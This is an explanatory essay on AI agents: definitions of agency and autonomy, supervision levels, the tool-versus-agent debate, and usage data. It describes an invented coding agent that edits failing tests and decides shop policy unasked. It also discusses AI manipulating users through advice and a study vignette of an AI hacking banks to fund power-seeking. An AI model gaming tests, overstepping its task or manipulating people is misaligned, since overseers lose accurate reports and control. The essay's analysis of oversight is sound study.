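# Describing AI systems that act without direct human control: concepts of agency and ways to study it

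## What it means for an AI system to act without direct human control

Some AI systems carry out long sequences of actions without a person choosing each one. A user states a goal, often in ordinary language, and the system chooses the steps. For example, it opens files, writes and runs programs, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers and researchers call such systems AI agents. Broadly, an agent is any system that selects actions that affect its surroundings, though several authors have proposed stricter definitions.

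People still influence an AI system that acts without their direct control. They train it, give it its task, limit what it may access and can usually switch it off. They leave the individual steps to the system, to a degree that varies from case to case. The extent to which a system operates without human involvement is usually called its autonomy. Most of the vocabulary for describing such behaviour comes from philosophy, economics and the study of cause and effect, and is much older than the systems.

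### An invented example

The following example is invented, but coding agents routinely take every kind of step in it. A developer at a small online shop types to a coding agent, "Customers say the total is wrong when they use a discount code, please fix it", and goes to lunch.

The system lists the files in the shop's code and searches them for the word "discount". It opens the file that calculates prices and runs the existing tests, which are small programs that compare the code's results with known answers. They all pass, so they don't cover the error. The system then writes a short program that prices a basket of ten items at $1.29 each with 10% off. The shop's code discounts each item separately, rounds $1.161 down to $1.16 and charges $11.60. Taking 10% off the whole basket gives $11.61. The system changes the code so that it rounds once, at the end. On the next run, two of the old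 tests fail because their expected totals came from the old method. The system updates those two totals and runs the tests a third time. They all pass, and it writes a four-line summary for the developer.

The developer decided:

- that the total needed fixing, and that an agent would do it
- which code the system could read and change
- that it could run commands without asking first

The system decided:

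- where to look
- that the complaint was about rounding, and not about tax or expired codes
- that the shop should round once per basket
- that the two old tests were wrong and the new code was right
- that the job was finished

Some of these decisions are minor technical ones, but the rounding rule is a question of shop policy, and nobody had asked the system to decide it. A careful reviewer would want to know about the edited tests, since changing a failing test can make it pass even if the code is wrong. In this list, "decided" means only that several continuations were possible at each point and the system's output determined which one happened. Philosophers disagree about whether the word can mean more than that when applied to a machine.

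### From a language model to an agent

The core of a coding agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. Software draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, then train it further to give useful answers and complete tasks.

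On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The computer scientist Ian Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls it a "stateless inference engine", which takes a prompt and returns a response. If the response is an instruction to run tests, the model has only produced text, and no tests run.

A second piece of software, the scaffold, turns that line into an event. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which that nonprofit evaluator of AI systems publishes its measurements, describes the scaffold as the part that gives the model tools and manages the interaction loop. A tool in this engineering sense is an operation that the scaffold can carry out on request, such as a file search or a payment. (Whether the whole system is itself a tool, in the everyday sense, is a separate matter.) In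 his survey of the designs now in use, Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, breaks the loop into steps that fit the shop example closely:

1. The scaffold collects an observation from the surroundings, for instance the output of the last test run.
2. It retrieves any stored notes that bear on the current step.
3. It passes both to the model, and the model proposes an action, such as replacing a line in the pricing file.
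4. A checker compares the proposal with the rules: whether the request has the right form, and whether the system has permission.
5. The scaffold executes the action, stores the result, and returns to the first step.

The loop ends when the model outputs a final message instead of another action, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. A language model in such a loop is a language-model agent.

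Stored notes matter in long jobs, which produce more text than a model can take in at once. The scaffold therefore condenses old material into summaries, or the model writes notes to a file and reads them later. If the notes are good, a new copy of the model can use them to continue the job without any other record of the earlier work.

Much of the remaining human control is in the checking step. Xu recommends basing the checks on how easily someone can undo an action. A read-only search can go straight through, while a payment or an irreversible change should trigger further checks or a person's confirmation. The shop developer had waived confirmation for everything, so the edited tests went through without it, just as the file search did.

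Two agents with the same model can behave differently if their scaffolds differ. In the shop repair, a scaffold that made the test files read-only would have forced a different ending with the same model. A measurement of what a model can do is therefore a measurement of the model and the scaffold together. Before METR measures a new model, its staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and adjust it to remove spurious failures.

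### Five basic terms

A mouse is easier to reason about than a shop's pricing code. Suppose a mouse stands at a fork in a corridor, and an experimenter has put cheese at the end of either the left or the right arm. The mouse turns once and either gets the cheese or gets nothing.

The **environment** is everything outside the agent that supplies its observations or is affected by its actions. The mouse's environment is the corridor and the cheese, while the coding agent's includes the shop's files and the computer that runs them.

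A **policy** is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Always turn left" is a policy for the mouse, and so are "turn left or right with equal chance" and "turn towards the smell of cheese".

Foster uses the same notion to separate older automatic systems from language-model agents. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state, works unattended for months, but it executes a policy that a developer wrote beforehand, which lists the corrections to make if the servers drift from that state. A language-model agent receives a goal and generates a course of action that nobody had written down. Foster concedes that this distinction needs care, because the model is a fixed mathematical function while it runs. In the strict sense, its policy existed before the shop developer typed anything. During the run, the agent generated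 the plan, which was to search, reproduce the fault, and change the rounding.

A **utility function** assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Suppose the mouse's utility is 1 for eating and 0 for going hungry, and the cheese is on the left eight days in ten. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is under that policy. Always turning left has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and turning at random has 0.5. If the smell of the cheese is reliable, following it has an expected utility of 1, so a mouse that maximises expected utility follows the smell.

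The size of the numbers is arbitrary. With 30 for eating and 10 for hunger, the three policies earn 26, 20 and 30, and their ranking stays the same. The description holds as long as the mouse behaves as if it were maximising these numbers, even if its brain doesn't contain them.

**Causal graph.** A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each thing that can vary and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly influences the second. For the mouse that follows its nose, the graph has three nodes and three arrows:

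- position of the cheese → direction of the turn
- position of the cheese → meal
- direction of the turn → meal

There is no arrow from the mouse's turn to the cheese's location, because turning left does not move the cheese to the left. If the mouse always turns left, there is also no arrow from the cheese's location to the turn, because the mouse turns the same way wherever the cheese is.

An **intervention** is a deliberate change to one part of a system or its surroundings, made to find out what else changes. It can settle questions that observation alone cannot. Suppose the cheese is on the left every day for a month, and the mouse turns left every day. The mouse could be following the smell or simply always turning left, and the record fits both explanations. The experimenter then moves the cheese to the right. If the mouse turns right, the cheese's position affects which way it turns.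 If it still turns left, there is no sign of such an effect.

Intervening on a mouse's turn gives different information from observing it. If a mouse that follows smell turns right on its own, an observer can infer that the cheese is on the right. Carrying the mouse into the right arm reveals nothing about where the cheese is, though it may well change whether the mouse eats.

The same method applies to the coding agent. An investigator could add a line to the test file stating that the old totals are official shop policy, then rerun the shop repair and check whether the agent still overwrites them.

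### What these systems do as of late 2026

Agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person days. METR usually measures this ability by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

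The time horizon measures how hard a task is. METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can run unattended, since agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Equal proportional increases in the horizon are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

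Agents also work in large teams. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses a separate term, "agentic AI", for this arrangement. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Their compiler can compile the core of the Linux operating system.

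Nine months later, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a far larger team of 1,000 agents reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. People supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions, 47 lemmas already proved, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. The agents decided how to divide the work and worked out the proofs, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. None had internet access, and an automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

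AI systems do worse on work whose quality can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap in this direction is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for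 success, and much ordinary work has neither feature. The size of the gap is a reason not to treat a one-week horizon as equivalent to a week of work in an actual job.

### Three questions

AI systems that act without direct human control differ from tools in how much of their behavior human intentions can explain. A calculator's purpose and the intention of the person pressing the keys explain nearly everything it does. The shop developer's intention did not cover rounding, so it cannot by itself explain why the new total was $11.61.

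We might naturally say that the coding agent wanted the tests to pass, or that it believed the old totals were mistaken. These descriptions predict different behavior on the next job. An agent that wants passing tests will edit a correct test if that is the quickest way to get a pass, while an agent that wants correct totals will leave the test alone.

Such a claim is hard to test. The developer, who was away during the run, has only a log of that one run and a summary the model wrote, and both descriptions fit this evidence.

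## How describing an agent differs from describing a tool

A pocket calculator's function is to return the correct answer to the calculation someone enters. The user's intention explains why they entered those numbers. If 7 × 8 comes out as 54, either the user pressed a wrong key or the calculator malfunctioned, in which case an engineer can look for the broken part. Function, intention and malfunction are enough to describe most tools. According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025), research on information systems has traditionally treated artefacts this way, as passive things that people act upon.

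In the discount-code example, function and intention don't explain the coding agent's new rounding rule, and calling it a malfunction doesn't help much either. If the shop's owner wanted item-by-item rounding all along, the result is wrong even though every part of the system worked. Foster notes that when an ordinary program fails, the cause is typically one faulty function call, failed check or exhausted resource. An agent's failure may instead build up over a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

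A description of a system that chooses its own means also has to cover its goal. Foster lists questions about goals that ordinary programs rarely raise. May an agent create subgoals, and which constraints do they inherit? When should it give up? May an observation change the goal, or only the agent's beliefs about how to reach it? When the two old tests failed, the agent changed the tests, although the failures could have been evidence against the repair.

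An agent may make choices that nobody notices at the time. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that an agent adding a feature to a program also decides how long the feature keeps people's data and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. A developer who approves the code may never have considered either question.

### The main definitions

Computer scientists were already arguing about the word "agent" in the 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguished a weak notion from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

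- autonomy: it operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of agent language
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in good time
- pro-activeness: it can take the initiative in pursuit of a goal, as well as respond

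The stronger notion keeps all four properties and adds that the system is "either conceptualised or implemented using concepts that are more usually applied to humans", such as belief, intention and obligation. A system can therefore qualify because programmers built in data structures that stand for beliefs, or because people find it useful to describe the finished system as having them. Even a light switch could qualify in the second way, since someone could describe it as a helpful agent that passes current whenever it believes its owner wants light. Wooldridge and Jennings exclude the switch by requiring that the simplest consistent description of an agent use the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

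Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that mainly the weak notion of agency survived in AI research. They want to restore part of the stronger notion, the requirement that an agent's actions rest on its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and can be explained in terms of them. Their worked example is a simulated agent with three possible actions in a small maze. Its beliefs and preferences are explicit variables that anyone can inspect. A language model has no variables labelled as beliefs or preferences, so the criteria are much harder to apply to a coding agent built on one.

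Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to define the broadest class of agents. On their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. The definition requires this feedback but does not require the agent to communicate. A payroll program is not an agent under this definition because the payslips it prints don't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and stops until someone calls it again. An agent's "own agenda" can include goals that a designer gave it.

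A set of four properties from Chan and colleagues (2023) is closer to current concerns. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, used them to decide which commercial and open-source products to include in a public database of agents:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without "a precise specification of how to do so"
- directness of impact: its actions can affect the world "with little to no human mediation"
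- goal-directedness: it acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective
- long-term planning: it can work out an approach to a problem, construct a plan and execute the plan step by step

The words "as if" leave open what happens inside the system. A system counts as agentic if it shows some combination of the properties to a significant degree, but there is no set threshold, so Casper and colleagues had to judge borderline cases. They excluded products that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a chat assistant of the time.

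Foster's 2026 definition has four components, written (G, Π, M, E). G is a specification of the goal, which may be incomplete and may change. Π, the main addition, is a policy generator that determines courses of action while the system runs. M is memory that persists between interactions, and E is the set of actions and observations available to the system. Foster deliberately excludes authority because a system can be able to delete a database without having permission to, and permission depends on the agent's relationship with the person it works for. The definition also does not specify what counts as satisfying a goal.

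### Six test cases

In the following table, the scheduled script copies a shop's sales records every night at two o'clock, and the chess engine recommends moves that a person then plays. Franklin and Graesser classified the thermostat themselves, and Foster classified language models that lack memory. The other entries are based on the wording of each definition and are somewhat debatable.

| System | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Franklin and Graesser | Chan and colleagues | Foster |
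|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No: never takes the initiative | No: its answers don't affect its later input | No: has none of the properties | No: follows a fixed program |
| Thermostat | No: cannot communicate with other agents | Yes | Weakly: acts directly and as if towards a goal, but doesn't plan | No: its policy is fixed |
| Scheduled script | No: doesn't respond to changes | No: runs once, then stops | Barely: only its impact is direct | No: follows a fixed program |
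| Chess engine | No: recommends a move only on request | No: needs a person to play its moves | Partly: plans towards a win, but has no direct impact | No: searches a model of the game that engineers supplied |
| Chat assistant, one question | No: responds, but takes no initiative | No: stops after answering | Partly: chooses how to answer, but has no direct impact | No: has no lasting memory |
| Coding agent | Yes, if ordinary language counts as an agent language | Yes: its edits change the test results it reads next | Yes: has all four | Yes, if it keeps notes between interactions |

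The definitions differ most clearly on the thermostat. Franklin and Graesser accept it as an agent at the bottom of the scale, and admit that their definition is bound to "fail around the edges". But function, intention and malfunction already describe a thermostat completely, so a definition that includes it doesn't pick out the systems that need more than those three ideas. Foster's definition is better for that purpose because it excludes the thermostat, whose designer had already settled what it does at each temperature. Another approach, based on cause and effect, is to check whether a device would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

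Whether the chess engine meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions depends on how it is connected. If someone links it to an online chess site, where it plays its own moves and receives the replies, it meets them for as long as the games last. Similarly, they say that a spell checker that checks a finished document on request is typically not an agent, but one that corrects text as a person types might be. Foster's answer for the chess engine is the same whether or not it is linked to a site, because the rules of chess give it a complete model of what each move does. A coding agent has to find out, while it works, what a command will do and whether it can be undone.

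The chat assistant and the coding agent may contain the same language model, so their entries differ because of the scaffold. The scaffold also changes how harm can happen. Chat assistants often cause harm through a person who acts on the output, as Casper and colleagues point out. For example, a person might run malicious code that the model wrote, whereas an agent can run the code itself.

All four columns give the same answer for the coding agent, but none shows whether its goal was correct totals or passing tests. Only the stronger notion of Wooldridge and Jennings and the criteria of Wilson and colleagues include beliefs and intentions. The stronger notion has no method for finding out which beliefs and intentions a system has, and the maze example relies on labelled variables that a coding agent's language model lacks.

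### Kind or degree

Most of these properties come in degrees. Foster arranges systems on a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended policy generators. At each step, more of the behaviour is settled while the system runs rather than at the design stage. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the degree of agency depends on a system's goal-directedness, intelligence and range of actions. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no way to act on the world.

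A single scale can mislead, however, because a system may rank high in one respect and low in another. Wilson and colleagues describe a robot that can work alone on an orderly factory floor but not in a crowded public space, or that can navigate by itself but relies on people to set its goals. The chess engine plans better than any person but has no direct effect on the world.

The difference between a tool and an agent is better described as one of degree, although it has a practical consequence that can look like a difference of kind. If a designer has fixed a system's policy in advance, engineers can inspect and test that policy before anyone uses the system. If the system generates its policy while it runs, engineers can only test the generator beforehand, because the policy doesn't exist yet. The same coding agent can fit either description, depending on the task. A developer's request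 to rename a file explains nearly everything the agent does, but when the request is to fix the totals, much of the agent's behaviour depends on how it fills in the details that the request leaves out.

### The case for keeping powerful AI a tool

If agency is a matter of degree, developers might be able to build very capable AI with little of it. An influential version of this argument came from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was assessing a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. His argument runs roughly as follows:

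1. An intelligent program considers possible actions and scores them before it carries any of them out.
2. If scoring is a separate step in the code, programmers can follow it with an instruction to display the best action and the reasons for it, instead of an instruction to execute it.
3. A program that only calculates and displays has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive its user.
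4. Its advice would still be extraordinarily useful, even for working out how to build safe agents.

Karnofsky concluded that people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since practically all existing software could work that way. He was "not highly confident" that intelligence always involves separate steps of considering and scoring. Some people objected that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. Others objected that developers would build agents anyway, in a race for power. Karnofsky thought that developers so careless would also ignore theories of safe agents, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

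Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how companies develop AI. People value AI systems for the services they provide, such as translation or engineering design. Many systems with bounded tasks could together provide every such service, including developing new ones. AI could then speed up AI research without a central self-improving agent. Drexler also argues that a collection of services is not equivalent to one agent maximising one utility function, even if each component is rational. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which would handle multilingual puns better than any human but would still be a translation app. Drexler's scheme includes agents, but as one type of product among others. His *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) traces common intuitions about intelligence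 to the fact that every earlier example evolved biologically.

Bengio and colleagues propose a specific design, which they call Scientist AI. It has one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities, for instance that a given event will happen. The argument for its safety depends on these premises:

- Explaining and predicting do not require acting. A system can propose hypotheses and good experiments without pursuing a goal in the world.
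- The training objective has a single best solution, namely the correct probabilities. More computing power should therefore bring the system closer to them, making it both more accurate and safer.
- Developers can keep predictions from steering events. A forecast of an election result might influence the vote, so the system could instead answer for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

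### Why tools might turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools on both economics and intelligence. Tools are at an economic disadvantage because people are slow. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes over each decision, making the rest instantaneous would only double its speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

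Branwen argues that thinking well involves many choices of action. A system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also imitate a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should never perform worse than the best tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. The argument also covers only performance, whereas Karnofsky's main concern was safety. A system that can take more actions has more ways to do damage.

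A more direct challenge to Karnofsky is that someone has to decide what goes into the summary at the display step, and it can leave out a plan's most important drawback. People also check advice less as they come to trust it. Drexler answers that the risk of manipulation depends on what developers optimise the advice for. If they reward a system for good results overall, it may do best by manipulating its clients into acting on its advice. If they instead score each option by what would happen if a client chose it, the system gains nothing from influencing the choice. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

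Training raises a further difficulty, because developers of neural networks don't write separate instructions for scoring and executing. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways unwanted goals might arise. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to earn more reward, which can favour behaviour nobody intended. Training on human text can lead a system to imitate people's goals along with their language. Branwen had regarded this sort of danger as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, proved good at imitating agents after training only to predict text. Drexler disputes part of the argument, saying that reward is a signal that changes a system during training and that it does not follow that the trained system seeks reward. This leaves open what the system does pursue, if anything, and Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

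### What has happened to the premises

Karnofsky's separation of advice from execution still holds in one important sense. In today's agents, the model proposes an action and the scaffold executes it, so developers can put a person between the two, but they often choose not to. Of the 67 systems that Casper and colleagues indexed at the end of 2024, about half had first been used in the previous six months. Cheong and colleagues report that software engineering agents have moved from suggesting code to writing, merging and deploying it. This is strong evidence against the expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default, and it supports Branwen's economic argument. It would have been impractical for people to approve every command from the 1,000 agents that worked on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

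Drexler's predictions have a more mixed record. That proof is close to what he described, since many agents worked on bounded pieces of a task that people had set. But a single general-purpose model can now write code, search for information and plan, so broad ability no longer requires a separate system for each service. Drexler also expected competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The shop's rounding rule and the choices about personal data suggest that people can hand over decisions without meaning to, by delegating a task that contains them.

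Scientist AI is a research plan, so its safety premises remain largely untested. The classifier that checked the Fermat agents' commands is a simpler counterpart to one part of the idea. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn their system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and telling it what happened. A scaffold already does this with a language model. Even if the design works, keeping it non-agentic would depend on who can use it and what software they connect to it.

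## Autonomy as freedom from instruction, supervision or authority

Definitions of an agent from the 1990s used "autonomous" in two ways. Wooldridge and Jennings meant that a system works without people's direct intervention, and Franklin and Graesser meant that it pursues its own agenda. A program that backs up a computer every night is autonomous only in the first sense. Later authors made both meanings more precise and added a third, which concerns who has authority over the system.

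### Three meanings

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as freedom from supervision. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which the agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Involvement can range from direct control to light supervision. The user is whoever made the original request, and may be another AI agent. An agent that keeps consulting the AI agent that made the request therefore has little autonomy in this sense, even if no person is involved.

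Luck and d'Inverno's *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development* defines autonomy by where a system's goals come from. In this framework, objects can act on their surroundings, and an object that serves a purpose is an agent. A teacup is therefore an agent while it holds someone's tea. A factory robot with the goal of fitting tyres is also an agent, but it isn't autonomous, because somebody else gave it that goal. An autonomous agent generates its goals from its own motivations.

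In the third meaning, from Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from outside. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and which that person can revoke. A coding agent working for a developer is "delegated", while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

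Revoking an agent's mandate, meaning its authority to act, is different from switching it off. If a company runs an agent for a customer, the customer can revoke the mandate and the company can shut the agent down. An agent without a mandate still has an owner, who keeps it running and can stop it.

### Five levels, by the user's role

Feng and colleagues divide freedom from supervision into five levels according to what the user does. They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

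| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and finds the reports. The agent suggests search terms, summarises on request and completes lines of code. | Decide everything; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
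| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research. It asks which topics to explore further and checks its references with the user. | Pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources and datasets. It asks for passwords, and for a yes or no to the report format it has picked. | Approve or reject certain actions, and help when the agent is stuck |
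| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and works around any obstacle it meets. | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ partly in the kind of question the user has to answer. At level 3 the user might have to say what they want from a report, whereas at level 4 the user confirms what the agent has already decided. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to learn a skill by practising it. Level 4 suits jobs with many small decisions in which mistakes do little harm.

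### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a much weaker agent can work unsupervised if its task is simple and well defined.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also separates the two. It describes agents along four dimensions, each with several levels. Roughly, these are how little outside control an agent is under (autonomy), how much it can affect (efficacy), how complicated its goals are (goal complexity) and how many domains it can work in (generality). The four ratings make up an agent's "agentic profile". A thermostat would rate high on autonomy and low on the other three. A coding agent whose user approves every command would have nearly the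 opposite profile.

Developers can change how closely users supervise an agent without changing the underlying model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default was for users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August 14 new sessions on several plans defaulted to sending each action to an automatic classifier instead, which blocks actions it flags as dangerous.

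Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when someone tries to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it more and more help until it reaches that rate, and the amount of help determines its level. How much help an agent needs depends heavily on its capability, so an agent that never consults anyone and usually fails would not reach level 5, even though its developer designed it to work entirely alone.

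*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent's autonomy is higher in practice than its configured level if users approve everything it proposes without looking. The paper recommends checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice incorrect proposals planted as a test.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind, which replaced one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic published the result to justify its new default. Still, the decline suggests that people stop reading the requests. In ordinary use, people approve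 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone is weak evidence of inattention. But the contrast with plans suggests that people supervise more carefully when an agent asks them fewer and larger questions.

### Four hard cases

Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs in the background of someone's application and does large numbers of calculations unattended, with a calculator as its only tool. It is highly autonomous in their sense, but it has no goals of its own and its user can withdraw the task. Calling it "highly autonomous" without explanation would mislead readers about what it might do.

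A web agent that chooses the shops, compares the products and fills the basket alone is at level 4, even if it asks before each purchase, because its user is only an approver. Asking for confirmation protects the user's money, but the agent still makes most of the decisions. The user might approve a pair of boots without learning that the agent had ignored every shop with slow delivery.

A self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can take the wheel at any moment is autonomous only in the sense that it drives itself, because the owner supplies the goal and holds the authority. It doesn't fit neatly into the five levels, which combine how much a user has to do with how much a user can do. In a car these can vary separately. The owner doesn't have to do anything during the trip, as at level 5, but can take over at will, as at level 2.

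Suppose a bookseller sets up an agent to trade old books online, pays for five years of computing and dies without telling anyone about it. The agent keeps trading without supervision. It still has the bookseller's goals, so it isn't autonomous in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. For Ferreira, it became autonomous when the bookseller died, unless somebody else took over the mandate. The death didn't change the software, so nobody could detect the difference by inspecting or testing the agent. Ferreira argues that every agent needs an identifiable owner with an effective way to shut it down, but the owners here may be heirs who have never heard of the agent.

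### How much autonomy agents have in use

Companies can roughly measure freedom from supervision in their own products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks.

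Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) independently checked this in *SWE-chat* with sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In their Claude Code data, the median was about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. This is plausible, although the figures don't measure how closely anyone was watching.

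The evidence is mixed on whether agents ask for help when they need it. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on half of their prompts, mostly by correcting it after it had finished. Their volunteers are early adopters and may be unusually demanding, but the result is still a reason not to rely on agents to recognise their own uncertainty.

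Run length is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a more direct measure, based on about 400,000 sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. By this standard, the shop's coding agent had more freedom than usual, because it chose the rounding rule and decided when the job was done.

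Some people now run several agents at once, which leaves less attention for each. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two tasks at once during the week studied.

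All these figures measure supervision. In nearly every case a person had set the task and could stop the agent, so the figures are not evidence that agents are becoming free from instruction or authority.

### Who people think caused the harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested whether an AI's autonomy affects how people explain a harmful outcome. Participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks. In another, the user asks it only to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the third, the AI decides for itself to seek power and hacks the banks to pay for it. Between 52 and 56 people read each version, then rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

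| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

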